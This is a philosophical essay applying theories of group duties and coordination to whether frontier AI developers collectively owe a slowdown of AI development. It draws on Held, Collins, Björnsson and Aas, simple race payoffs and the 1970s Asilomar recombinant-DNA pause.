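Collins sorts all groups into three types and illustrates each with a duty that someone has publicly said it has. In 2019, a newspaper editorial said that Britain had a duty to shelter more people fleeing conflict. Britain is a *collective*, her word for a group agent, because its parliament, ministries and courts together form a decision procedure. It can therefore have such a duty, but whether it does is a separate moral question.

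Collins calls a group a *coalition* if its members openly share certain goals and are disposed to work together towards them, but have no common way to decide. One example is conservatives in at least two countries, who a commentator wrote in 2017 had a duty to defend liberal democracy from Donald Trump's authoritarianism. A *combination* is any set of agents that is neither a collective nor a coalition. One example is the international community, whose states have different values and aims. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, said in 2012 that it had a duty to stop the bloodshed in Syria.

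Coalitions and combinations are both unorganised groups, so on this view neither can have duties. But a member of a coalition may presume that the others will do their part towards the shared goal, while a member of a combination has to predict for itself what the others will do.

### Classifying the groups in the AI race

Collins classes humankind as a combination, and AI gives little reason to reclassify it as a coalition, whose members must share a goal and be disposed to work with one another towards it. Many people oppose slowing AI, so humankind does not share that goal. Nearly everybody may share the goal of not being killed by AI, and Collins does allow for unspoken goals. She says that the customers in a café share the goal that no bomb goes off there, though none of them is thinking about it. But wanting to survive is different from wanting to slow AI, and billions of people have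 shown no disposition to work together on the pace of AI.

The frontier developers before mid-2026 were also a combination, even though they were all in the same business. Collins illustrates this with a tennis match against her friend Holly. Each player wants to win the match herself, so they have no goal in common. Bankers who each want only their own bank to survive are not a coalition either. Each developer likewise wanted to be the one in the lead. Some also wanted AI to be safe, but that had not yet become a shared goal of slowing down.

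By September 2026, developers had begun to endorse such a goal in public. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reports that major developers backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Rivals can share the goal of slowing frontier AI development because it does not favour any one of them. Collins also allows a coalition to unite around a broadly described goal when its members differ on the details, so developers who disagree about how much to slow down could still form one.

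It is less clear that these companies are disposed to act on the goal together. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), warns that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Companies have the disposition a coalition needs if they are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because then each hopes to race while its rivals slow. They cannot share that aim any more than opponents in tennis can share the aim of winning. The public endorsements justify treating these companies as a coalition for now. If one of them sped up while the others held back, that would be good evidence that it had never been part of the coalition.

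The coalition would still not include the whole field. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), so Chinese developers may well not share the goal. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* plausibly form a separate coalition of employees, most of whom cannot commit their employers to anything.

A joint accord adds promises to a shared goal. If parity holds, each company then owes the others what it promised. This gives the signatories better grounds for relying on one another, but they are still only a coalition if nobody can make decisions in the accord's name. If new evidence shows that the agreed pace is too fast, each company can propose a change, but no common body has to consider the evidence and respond. The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 are a coalition of this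 kind if the accord leaves all later decisions to the separate companies.

Companies negotiating an accord are harder to classify, because Collins requires little of a group agent. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch can be one, and so can corporations that fix prices together. Companies that settled a text by consensus might therefore have been a group agent while the talks lasted, and during that time they could have had a collective duty to include a limit on the speed of AI development.

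Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that the lines between the types are sometimes "razor-thin", since a few words between bystanders can create a group duty. Collins replies that besides talking, the members must be committed to the procedure and act as the group when they carry out its results. Negotiators who bargain only for their own companies, and treat nothing as settled until they sign, probably don't meet that standard. However, Gendreau (2020), in a review of *Group Duties*, finds the standard vague about how committed the members have to be.

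The last case is imaginary. Suppose all the frontier developers agreed to obey a council of their representatives that read the safety evidence each month and set a maximum pace. Together they would form a group agent, which could have a duty to slow the field. A treaty that set the pace by a fixed formula might bind the companies just as tightly, but it would not make them a group agent, because a fixed formula leaves no way to take account of reasons its drafters overlooked.

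The duty could exist before the council first voted on a slowdown. Collins discusses trail riders who have been choosing their route together when one of them falls from her horse. If they are already a group agent, their duty to help begins when she falls, before anyone discusses it. But the developers have no such duty until they have a procedure for making decisions together, even if they could set one up within a week. Collins requires that a group already be able to decide, and the developers are only able to become such a group.

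### Reliable results and shared harms

These verdicts conflict with the idea that any group able to get things done can have duties. Lawford-Smith first considers a cattle farm that will close if fewer than 60% of its regular customers place orders this month. Illness, travel and gifts of food happen to keep enough of them from ordering, and the farm closes. The customers closed the farm, so it was possible for them to do so. But with slightly different luck the farm would have survived, and that kind of possibility is too weak to support a duty.

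A well-known example from the philosopher Virginia Held is more difficult, because the good result would not be a fluke. Seven strangers are in a subway car when one of them attacks another. None of the remaining five could stop the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could. Everyone can see what needs doing, and a group of decent people would reliably do it without a leader. Lawford-Smith suggests that shared norms might serve as a decision procedure here, which would make the passengers a group agent. She is more confident in another answer, that each passenger has a duty to watch what the others do and fit in with it. She thinks a further duty held by the group would add nothing to these individual duties.

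Even if Lawford-Smith is wrong about the subway, the example gives only limited support to a collective duty to slow AI. The example depends on a shared aim and on roles so obvious that nobody has to assign them. For a slowdown, people would have to decide how slow to go, how to measure the pace and who will check it. Amodei and Lifland both want a slowdown, but they disagree about how slow to go.

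Another reason to think that unorganised groups have duties is that they cause harm. In Lawford-Smith's example, a hundred people drop litter into a small lake, one person each day, and the pollution kills the fish. The hundred together seem responsible for killing them. It is unfair to hold anyone responsible for an action they had no duty to avoid, so the group must have had a duty not to pollute the lake.

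Lawford-Smith accepts this link between responsibility and duty but argues in the opposite direction. She argues that only the individuals at the lake could have had the duty, so the group is not responsible. Each person is responsible for dropping some litter, and the blame for a hundred small offences need not add up to the blame for killing all the fish. Collins is more cautious about the link, because duties guide future decisions while blame responds to past conduct. In her *Response to Critics*, she says some moral reactions to an unorganised group may be fitting even if it had no duty.

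Each litterer at the lake had good reason to think that nobody else was littering. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, know about one another and warn publicly about the danger they are creating together, so they cannot plead the ignorance that partly excuses the litterers. This strengthens the case against each company separately, but it does not make the companies a single agent.

### A failure that belongs to nobody

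If the AI race ends in a catastrophe that a slower pace would have prevented, then on Collins and Lawford-Smith's view no single company had a duty to slow the field, and neither did the companies together. Each company may still have done wrong by endangering people, by breaking a promise or by failing to help organise the others. But Lawford-Smith notes that some steps towards organising a group take no more effort than a nod. If twenty witnesses let an attacker beat someone to death, it seems inadequate to say only that each failed to signal a willingness to help.

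Lawford-Smith accepts this implication. She suspects that other philosophers assign duties to unorganised groups because they are dissatisfied with it, but she replies that dissatisfaction does not justify saying something false. She even declines to call such suffering "avoidable", because no agent had control over whether it happened. Collins thinks unorganised groups can have abilities, so she can still say that the developers were able to prevent the catastrophe together, though nobody had a duty to prevent it.

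The view also seems to favour staying disorganised. Companies that create a body with power over the pace create something that can fail in its duty, and they can avoid this by keeping their agreement loose. The philosopher Bill Wringe raised a related worry that members could shed their duties simply by ceasing to be committed to a group. Collins answers that such people may still have duties of their own, including a duty to rejoin. Similarly, companies that avoid forming a common body may each be doing wrong. But as long as no group agent can set the pace, nobody fails in a duty to slow the field, however bad the result.

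## How an unorganised group might still have a duty

Many philosophers reject the idea that a group could let a preventable disaster happen without anyone failing in a duty to prevent it. Their starting point is *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?*, a 1970 paper by Virginia Held, whose subway example Lawford-Smith tries to explain without a group duty. Held argues that a random collection sometimes can be responsible, and that what it is responsible for depends on how obvious the right course of action was.

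### Two emergencies

In the subway car, it is obvious that the passengers should pull the attacker off his victim. If they all stay in their seats, Held considers the group responsible for not stopping him. In her other example, a few passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him together, but they disagree about how, and nobody gets him out in time. Held considers this group responsible for not organising itself to choose a method, but not for failing to use the right one, because it wasn't obvious which method was right.

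Both verdicts concern responsibility after the event. But if it is unfair to hold people responsible for failing to do something they had no duty to do, as Lawford-Smith agrees, then the passengers had a duty to stop the attack and the passers-by had a duty to organise.

Some critics doubted that Held's groups were really unorganised. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, reports the philosopher Stanley Bates's objection that the people in Held's examples have at least an informal way of deciding and discuss what they might do together. By Collins's permissive standard, they might then be small group agents, like the friends who agree on lunch. The objection fits the passers-by, who are already arguing about methods, better than it fits passengers who sit in silence.

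Held's two conclusions also differ in how far they challenge the agency argument, which holds that only groups able to make decisions can have duties. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, notes that when a collection fails to organise, Held holds each individual responsible for not helping to turn it into an organised group. Collins could accept that, since she too thinks that individuals can have duties to help a group organise. But she cannot accept Held's conclusion that the subway passengers, as a group, should have acted.

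### Who has the duty and who needs to hear about it

Collins's later version of the agency argument starts from the idea that duties guide decisions. Wringe accepts something close to this in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*. He thinks a statement about a duty makes sense only if it has an addressee, someone whose attitudes or behaviour might change if they accepted it. But the addressee need not be the one who has the duty. If young children at a theatre ought not to make a lot of noise, the addressees are their parents, who have the separate task of keeping the children quiet. Similarly, the addressees of an unorganised group's duty are its members, who can deliberate even though the group cannot.

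On Wringe's view, an unorganised group's duty can give its members different duties of their own. His example is Germany in 1945, when one might think the German people had a duty to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable for their crimes. After the Allied victory, no group agent could do this for the German people, and no individual German could do it either. But individuals could help to build a state with a just legal system, and Wringe thinks their duty to do so came from the duty of the people as a whole.

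This reply often leaves it unclear which individuals must do what. Wringe admits this, but he thinks it would be a problem only if the duties themselves had no definite content. People in complicated situations often take a long time to work out what their duties are, and nobody concludes from this that they have none.

A more serious objection is that the group's duty is superfluous. We would naturally say that a noisy two-year-old has no duty at all and that only the parents have one. Collins takes a similar view of unorganised groups, arguing that the value of an outcome and the group's ability to produce it are enough to explain why each member must do something. Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, maintains that group duties can create and explain individual duties. In the German example, however, the importance of the trials and the Germans' joint ability to hold them seem to explain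 the individual duties just as well. The example therefore makes the idea of a group duty intelligible without proving that such duties exist.

Even so, whether it makes sense to say that an unorganised group has a duty affects how people read an appeal to slow AI. When Gao writes that "we must coordinate", he can mean all the companies together and still expect each company's board to respond. His sentence can make sense without being shorthand for a list of separate duties.

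### Duties without decisions

Björnsson's *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, a reply to Collins's book in the *Journal of Social Ontology*, challenges the link between duties and decisions. In one example, a destitute woman called Fara finds a stranger's wallet on the next seat, and it never crosses her mind to keep it. Her good character explains why she fulfils her duty not to take the money, yet she doesn't seem to decide anything.

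Collins could loosen the meaning of "decide" to cover Fara's restraint, but it might then also cover strangers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble. In Björnsson's version, one of them starts towards the swimmer and others follow, each coordinating with the people nearest to them. They form a human chain and get everyone back safely without ever committing themselves to a common procedure. If Fara's restraint counts as a decision, the strangers' rescue seems to count as one too.

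Collins replies that Fara deserves praise only if she made relevant decisions earlier, such as what kind of person to become, and that otherwise we may admire her but not praise her. Collins also points out that a duty bearer must be able to fulfil at least one of its duties by making a decision, but not all of them. Fara can do that, and Collins thinks the strangers as a group cannot. This answers the wallet example, but Björnsson also asks why the strangers cannot decide, when they would only need one person to suggest a plan and the others to agree.

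Collins answers that a duty bearer must already be able to decide, whereas the strangers would first have to become a group agent. Björnsson doubts that this difference matters. Some parliamentary procedures take years and require votes both before and after a general election, while the strangers could agree on a rescue in moments. Organised groups are not always more reliable either, since some countries struggle to form a government. Wringe compares such a group to a borrower who has no cash but can get some from the bank, and so still has to repay a loan.

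But Collins is concerned less with speed than with the group's lack of a mind that a decision could guide. The borrower already has beliefs and intentions before she goes to the bank, whereas Collins thinks there are only individual minds until the strangers organise. Björnsson himself finds a related argument promising, that each stranger may respond to the reasons for a rescue while the group as such does not.

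On Björnsson's own account, which does not mention decisions, a group has a duty to do something if it is morally important that the group does it, and if the group would be sure to do it, in a normal way, as long as its members cared as much as morality can demand. For example, the passengers on a small ferry could capsize it by all moving sideways at once. He thinks they have a duty not to, even if they are sitting quietly after a day's work and none of them needs to do anything to prevent it, because the ferry will stay upright if they care about one another as they should.

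When a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each of the two invented labs, both race if they count only their own losses. The same catastrophe would mean a loss of 100,000 for the rest of the world. If each lab gave that loss just 1% of the weight it gives its own, it would treat a catastrophe as a loss of 1,100 and slow down whatever its rival did. Morality surely demands at least that much concern for strangers, so on Björnsson's account the labs have a duty to slow down together.

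The real developers are a harder case because they disagree about the facts. Someone who cares deeply about strangers might still race if they think catastrophe is very unlikely and AI will soon cure most major diseases. So proper concern would not guarantee any particular slowdown, but it would more reliably lead the developers to find out how great the danger is and to prepare a way to slow down in case they need one.

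### Asking what "we" should do

Schwenkenbecher thinks that Collins should start with what people know and how the problem looks to them, rather than with what type of group they form. The trail ride that Collins discusses was Schwenkenbecher's own example. After her friend Jane fell, she and the other rider, Alice, stopped to help, and Schwenkenbecher concluded that she should tend to Jane while Alice minded the horses. On her account, people should reason as a "we" when, given their evidence, acting together is morally the best option. Each person asks what they should all do, and then what their own part is.

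One of Collins's examples shows the advantage of reasoning this way. Ben and Laura see a swimmer drowning but can't communicate with each other. The swimmer's best chance is for both to attempt a rescue. They could instead phone for help, but that is less likely to work and also takes both of them, because one has the phone and the other knows the number. If they choose different plans, the swimmer will certainly drown.

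Ben should attempt the rescue if Laura does, and help with the call if she does that instead. So he can't decide what to do by asking only how he should respond to her, and Laura is in the same position. But if each asks what the two of them should do, the answer is obviously to attempt the rescue.

Collins thinks that ordinary individual reasoning is enough. Ben and Laura both know that they share a goal and that a rescue is the best way to achieve it, so each can presume that the other will attempt one. However, attempting the rescue is worthwhile only if the other person does too. Ben can expect Laura to attempt it only if she expects him to, and so on. Collins therefore assumes that each can expect the other to act, which is what needed explaining.

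Another, more troubling objection from Collins is that Ben's ability to reason from the pair's point of view does not show that the pair has a duty. She could reason from her dog's point of view about what it ought to do, but that would not give the dog a duty. One possible answer is that a dog cannot take part in the reasoning, while Ben and Laura, the only members of the "we", both can. This makes it plausible that they have a duty together, though a sceptic can still insist that there are only two duties, Ben's and Laura's.

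If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each of the two labs, each does better for itself by racing, but their combined payoff is 90 if both slow, 70 if only one does and 60 if neither does. A lab that asked what "we" should do would therefore conclude that both should slow. But it could be wrong about its rival. If Ben and Laura choose different plans, neither gets what they want, whereas a lab that slows alone gets −5 while its rival gets 75. A lab therefore needs evidence about its rival before it can treat slowing as its part in a joint plan. On Schwenkenbecher's approach, whether the developers have a duty together depends partly on how much they know about one another.

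### Being ready in case the others are

*Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas, 2015) begins with what group members owe when others will not do their part. Suppose a tow-truck company has agreed to tow some cars, but none of its workers cares about the job. If each had to work only when the others did, their shared indifference would excuse them all, and nobody would have to check whether the others were willing. To close this loophole, Lawford-Smith proposed that each member of a group with a duty must either do their part or reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas thinks her proposal is too strict about people's beliefs and too lenient about their motives.

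Aas illustrates this with the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. Only the guards can remove him, and only by killing him, which no guard can do alone. Surveillance prevents them from planning it together. A guard who makes the first move and gets no help will suffer terribly, so none of them has a duty to start. But no guard can reasonably believe that the others would refuse to join in, because they seem to be decent men who are disgusted by Caligula's crimes.

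Aas thinks the bodyguard as a group nevertheless has a duty to kill Caligula. Each guard's duty is to be prepared to do his part if he becomes sure enough that the others will do theirs. A guard who would falter at that point has already failed in his duty, even if the opportunity never comes.

Aas thinks a group has a duty whenever every member has a duty to be ready and the members would be reasonably likely to act together if they were all ready. On this view, the strangers on the beach have a duty to save the swimmer as soon as each has a duty to be ready, whereas Collins thinks they must organise first. *Distributing Collective Obligation* also defends the claim that such groups are agents. Being able to act means being able to succeed by trying, and an unorganised group tries when each member acts on a willingness to do their part if the others do theirs.

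Aas resolves the six-claim puzzle by denying claim 4, that the developers and states are not an agent. Wringe, Björnsson and Schwenkenbecher instead deny claim 3, that only agents can bear duties. Collins would reply to Aas that the human chain is just a series of individual decisions. If trying and succeeding together is enough to make a group an agent, many crowds are agents, and it becomes less clear that being an agent is enough to have a duty.

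Aas does set limits on when an unorganised group has a duty. Lawford-Smith argued that the German army could not have assassinated Hitler, because mistrust kept too many officers from signalling that they were willing. Aas replies that this depends on whether they could have overcome the mistrust, for instance by giving up a code of honour that stopped them from deceiving the secret police. If they could, each officer also had to be ready to help overcome it. But if the obstacles truly could not be overcome, Aas agrees that the army had no duty to kill Hitler.

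Hassabis has said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused. If he meant it, he was declaring this kind of readiness. How sure a developer must be of the others depends on the stakes, as it did for the two invented labs. The real developers are also much freer than Caligula's guards. They can talk publicly and let outsiders inspect their work, and a company that slows first risks its revenue and its lead, whereas a guard who acted first risked his life. American and Chinese companies have fewer ways to reassure one another, so Aas's argument better supports a duty for American developers than one for the whole field.

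### How much is obvious to the developers

Held's subway passengers know that an attack is happening, know that the others know it too, and can see what to do. By September 2026, the leading American developers had similar shared knowledge of the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as companies, and other major developers had publicly backed Amodei's call, so each could know that the others were worried about the speed of development and that the others knew it was worried too. The evidence is weaker for xAI, which was missing from the statement, and for Chinese developers.

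Schmid thinks a group is responsible for failing to act only if its members know together that the failure is *theirs*, which takes more than knowing the facts. He cites the physicist Ernst Mach, who boarded a bus, saw a man in a mirror and thought how shabby he looked, without realising he was looking at himself. An executive who deplores "the race" as something other companies are doing makes a similar mistake, which Gao avoids in writing that "we must coordinate".

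The comparison with the subway fails when it comes to what to do, because the proposals range from Amodei's slower pace to Lifland's pause and the near-halt in the open letter of October 2025. Supporters of all these proposals think that AI development is now going too fast, but even a modest slowdown is a less obvious step than pulling the attacker away, because the passengers can see whether they are pulling. Developers who agreed only to go "slower" would still have to settle what to measure, how much to reduce it and who would check. Amodei has put figures on his own proposal, but the other developers have no obvious reason to choose those figures over someone else's.

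It is much more obvious that the developers should organise themselves to decide. People who disagree about the right pace can agree that the world needs a way to set one, and many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did not want a pause. They disagree about who should do the organising. Schulman wants the companies to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved, while Wolfe wants democratic processes to set the pace. But both steps could happen at once, unlike racing and pausing.

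By Held's standard, the developers therefore resemble the passers-by at the collapsed building more than the subway passengers. They can already be responsible for failing to organise, but not yet for failing to adopt a particular pace. Since Held holds individuals responsible for the failure to organise, she and Collins would currently ask much the same of each developer.

A clear enough emergency would change this. Suppose every developer was running AI agents of the same design, and these agents began breaking into hospitals. The need to switch them off would be as obvious as the need to stop the attack in the subway. On Held's view, the developers could then be responsible as a group if they failed to do it.

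### What separate duties leave out

If each developer has a duty to be ready to slow down, to tell the others so and to help organise them, it may not matter whether they also have a duty together. Schmid tests this with another version of the subway attack. One passenger calls the police and asks the others to help her stop the attacker, but nobody will even look at her. The victim suffers further injuries before the police arrive.

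That passenger has done nothing wrong, but she belongs to the group that failed to act, because the others should have acted with her. She is a counterexample to Held's claim that if a group is responsible for failing to act, every member is responsible to some degree. Schmid concludes that the passengers are responsible together, but that the blame falls on those who refused.

In an example from Björnsson, you, Kim and Jo could save a drowning swimmer together, but Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, and none of you has any evidence of this. Björnsson thinks the three of you have a duty to save the swimmer, though you yourself have no duty even to signal that you are willing. Collins replies that you do have a duty to signal if you lose nothing by it, because Kim and Jo would then know that the failure was theirs alone. That is a good reason for a developer to announce its conditions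 for slowing down even when it expects its rivals to ignore them.

In both examples, somebody refuses to help. Separate individual duties explain less when everyone has an excuse. Schmid discusses a case from the philosopher Sara Rachel Chant in which three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave up a last sip of water, but lowering a gun would be too dangerous for any of them. Chant thinks that none of the three is individually responsible for the child's death, but that they are responsible together.

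Developers who say they race only because their rivals do are describing a similar standoff. Schmid suggests that the three are responsible for the child's death because they choose to threaten one another instead of helping. The developers likewise chose to race. But the fact that they had a choice also weakens the claim that nobody is individually at fault. Anyone who freely joined the standoff may have done wrong by drawing a gun, and a list of separate duties can include a duty not to draw one.

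A more practical difference is when each duty ends. A company can fulfil its individual duty by announcing that it is ready to slow down and attending talks with its rivals, even if the talks fail. But if the developers together have a duty to slow the field, they have not fulfilled it until the field slows, so each still has a reason to look for another way after a round of talks fails. Collins could get a similar result by saying that each company must keep taking steps for as long as those steps might help. If she made individual duties that open-ended, it would matter less in practice whether there was also a collective one.

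The dispute matters even less for deciding whom to address, because Collins and Wringe would both direct an appeal about slowing AI to people and organisations that can deliberate, such as company boards and governments.

Blaming a group requires more care, because any penalty falls on its members. Petersson imagines someone who dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted. In a purely causal sense, the death depends on every pair who didn't lift it, but it would be unjust to blame them all. Petersson would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. By that standard, a government or newspaper that blames "the AI industry" for a catastrophe should exempt anyone in it who did all they could to organise a slowdown.

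The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö defends a harsher view. He compares collective responsibility to strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for harm its product causes even if it was not at fault. Petersson objects that the main purpose of strict liability is to compensate victims and prevent harm, not to punish people who deserve it. His objection is compatible with a law that makes frontier developers share the cost of the damage they cause. A government could justify such a law without first proving that the developers had a collective duty or that any one of them was to blame.

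## How a duty to organise falls on each agent

Held and Collins would both expect each frontier developer to help organise the others. Collins calls this a collectivization duty. A single company or state can fulfil such a duty alone, and nobody yet has a duty to slow the field itself, so the six-claim puzzle needs a change only to claim 2, which requires a duty to have a bearer.

### Conditions and steps

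Collins introduced the idea in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* for situations where only a group agent could do some morally desirable thing and no such group exists. Individuals must then take steps towards forming the group, and once it exists, the group has the duty to act. Her 2019 book extends the principle to groups that can succeed without becoming agents. Together, the two versions make the duty depend on five conditions:

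1. The outcome is morally important.
2. No single agent can bring it about, and no other group is better placed to do so.
3. The agents in question could bring it about together. Each can contribute, and if enough of them did, the result would follow reliably and not by luck.
4. They would actually use this ability if each took the steps that the duty requires.
5. Each can take those steps at a reasonable cost.

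If AI development ought to slow, the frontier developers and their governments meet the first two conditions. They probably meet the third as well, since the field would slow if they all chose to slow it. It is less certain that they meet the fourth. Lawford-Smith, who also defends duties to organise, concedes that even if everyone fulfils them, the group may still fail to agree on a goal, on who does what or on who leads. She thinks a group is more likely to succeed if it already has some structure. Companies and states have more structure than strangers on a beach, because each has officials who can negotiate and sign agreements on its behalf.

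The steps have to be "responsive" in Collins's special sense. On the definition Björnsson quotes, one agent is responsive to another if it acts on the other with the aim of getting it to respond to its reasons or duties. A lab that privately hopes for a slowdown is not being responsive, and neither is one that publishes a warning without caring who reads it.

A lab that wants a joint limit would start by giving the others good reason to believe that it will do its part if they do theirs. "We would slow down if everyone did" is a weak signal, since a lab that intended to race could say the same. Naming the measure, the limit, the starting date and the inspectors is a stronger signal, because others could then easily catch the lab breaking its word. The philosopher Brian Carey, in an abstract published by University College Dublin, asks what should count as a credible commitment to organise,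 and notes that such signals give the other members vital information.

The lab then has to watch how the others respond and adjust. If a rival accepts everything except the inspectors, the lab should suggest different ones. If the rival doesn't answer, the lab can try the rival's investors or its government. The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2018) adds in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics* that once a joint body exists, its members must carry out the roles it gives them, monitor it, and put pressure on it if it neglects its task.

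People have a duty to organise, as companies and states do. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that individuals should signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than by acting separately. An engineer cannot commit her employer to a slowdown, but she can tell her colleagues that she would support one, which makes it easier for the board to propose it. If the company has a duty to help organise the field, she may also have a duty to use her position to get it to do so.

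### Predicting what others will do

Not every group needs to become an agent. In her *Precis of Group Duties*, Collins describes the collectivization duty as one of two types of coordination duty. The other, a responsiveness duty, requires people to adjust to one another while aiming directly at the result, without first forming a group agent. Under both duties, how each person should reason depends on whether the others share their goal.

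Suppose two labs can prepare for a joint limit by developing either common danger tests or a common way to measure computing power. Each project needs staff from both labs, and both labs know the tests would be more useful. If the labs have no common goal, each has to ask, "What should I do, given what the other will probably do?" Collins calls this I-reasoning. A lab that expects its rival to work on measurement should do the same, even though the tests would be better.

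If both labs openly want a joint limit, they form a coalition, and Collins thinks each should presume that the other will do its part in the best plan. So each assigns its staff to the tests. Collins calls this coalition-reasoning and, in her reply to critics of *Group Duties*, places it between I-reasoning and the we-reasoning that Schwenkenbecher recommends. Like an I-reasoner, a coalition-reasoner asks what she herself should do, but she may assume more about the others.

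An agent's assumptions about the others should depend on the goal they really share. Collins mentions people who face climate change together but whose common goal is still a comfortable life. Each of them should presume that the others will go on pursuing comfort, and do the best she can for the climate given that. Likewise, companies in the same trade association may share only the goal of selling more AI. A lab that wants a slower field should then expect the other members to oppose costly limits, and it should look for steps that would help despite their opposition.

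### Better habits or better groups

Lawford-Smith describes two ways to improve the chances of acting together, one of which is for people to become more responsive to one another. She imagines a student who sees others painting signs for a protest and, without anyone telling her to, starts attaching the finished signs to sticks. If enough people have this habit, a single event can prompt them all to act. She also imagines prisoners in labour camps who cannot communicate but are all prepared to die for freedom, so that one act of defiance starts an uprising.

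The other way is to create a group agent, which can assign roles that nobody would have thought to take on. Lawford-Smith considers this slightly more reliable, because responsiveness is enough only when the task is as clear as it was in Held's subway car. In AI, responsiveness might be enough for sharing warnings. If one lab found a dangerous flaw and published it, the others would know to check their own models. But responsiveness alone would not set a pace for the whole field.

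### How biologists organised a pause

Molecular biologists used both methods in the 1970s. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called to warn him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg talked to colleagues and put off the experiment. His decision made his own laboratory safer but did not bind anyone else.

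The problem became more urgent in June 1973, when scientists at a conference in New Hampshire learned that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. Many more laboratories would soon be able to do experiments like Berg's. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee in April 1974.

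In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes they did not naturally have, for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee.

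About 140 scientists from the United States and other countries attended the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar on the Californian coast. They replaced the general pause with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. For some work, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines, based on these recommendations, that bound the researchers it funded.

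The pause started before there was any group agent that could order it. The signatories said publicly what they would give up, named the experiments precisely and asked others to join, so their letter was a strong signal in Collins's sense. It also turned scattered researchers into a coalition. To make the rules last, they could persuade an existing group agent, the NIH, to take on the job instead of creating a new one. Kahn counts persuading an existing agent as a way of fulfilling the duty to organise.

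The comparison with AI is weakest on money. Most of the biologists relied on public grants, so their funder could enforce the rules by withholding money, whereas frontier developers raise theirs from investors and customers. The biologists also had no large profits to compete for yet. Stanford did apply for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, but Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Competition had begun to strain the rules by 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a rival group to copy the insulin gene of rats, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

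The small number of laboratories also helped, because their leaders knew one another and could settle much by telephone. There are few frontier AI developers too, but the American and Chinese ones have much weaker ties to each other. The biologists gave up only certain experiments, for about seven months, and had plenty of other work to do. The case is good evidence that a few respected insiders can organise a field quickly, but not that companies would follow them if it meant sacrificing their main business.

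### What a first step is worth

The invented race helps to show when a first step is worth taking. When a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each lab, each expects 45 if both slow and 30 if both race, so an agreement to slow that held would be worth 15 to each. Suppose one lab can raise the chance of such an agreement by 5 percentage points by publishing its terms, and that both labs will race without an agreement. Publishing is then worth 5% of 15, or 0.75, to that lab.

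The agreement would also lower the chance of a catastrophe by 15 percentage points, from 20% to 5%. For everyone outside the labs, the step is therefore worth 5% of 15%, or 0.75%, of the harm a catastrophe would do them. If that harm is 100,000, the step is worth 750 to them, a thousand times what it is worth to the lab. These figures cover only agreements that hold, which at this level of harm means agreements with enforcement.

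A high chance of failure is a poor excuse for not taking a step, if that is what an executive means by objecting that one company's step makes no difference. For a lab that counts outsiders' losses as fully as its own, an agreement would be worth about 15,000, so a step that brings a loss of 1 is worth taking if it raises the chance of agreement by just one in 15,000.

The objection that one agent's action makes no difference is no stronger when success depends on a threshold. Suppose a government will open talks only if at least ten companies ask for them. A company's request then changes the outcome only if exactly nine others ask. But a company that doesn't know how many others will ask has some chance of being the tenth, and that chance multiplied by the value of the talks may be large.

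If the objection is that the rivals will refuse whatever the company does, the calculation supports it, because the company's efforts wouldn't raise the chance of agreement at all. But a company can seldom be sure of this before asking its rivals.

A step towards organising can also protect outsiders more than slowing alone does, relative to what the lab gives up. Against a rival that races, a lab that slows gives up 35 and reduces outsiders' expected loss by 5,000, or about 143 for each unit it gives up. A lab that signals gives up 1 and reduces their expected loss by 750. This does not show that a lab may signal instead of slowing, since it can often do both. But a lab that thinks it would give up too much by slowing alone has no similar excuse for not signalling.

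### Why contributors owe more than bystanders

Whether agents meet Collins's conditions depends on what they could achieve together, so a wealthy foundation might meet them as easily as an AI company. Kahn gives an additional reason to act to people who will probably contribute to a future injustice. She argues that they must take precautions now, just as people who put on a fireworks display must take precautions against hurting anyone. If they cannot prevent the injustice separately, their precaution must be to help organise those who could prevent it together.

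Kahn writes about structural injustice, which people reproduce by following ordinary rules and habits. For example, zoning boards, landlords and employers may together leave single mothers at risk of homelessness, though none of them intends it. Kahn explains why people in such cases have no duty to simply stop contributing. They often can't tell which of their actions contribute, and they could avoid contributing altogether only by withdrawing from social life, which is too much to ask and would do very little for the victims. Working together to change the rules is less of a burden on each person and achieves more.

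Kahn's case for organising applies to AI developers, but most of her case against requiring restraint does not. A frontier developer knows which of its activities add to the danger, and its staff could live decent lives if it trained a less capable model. Its restraint may also achieve something even if the others keep racing, as it does in Gan's model. So a developer cannot use Kahn's argument to show that its only duty is to attend talks.

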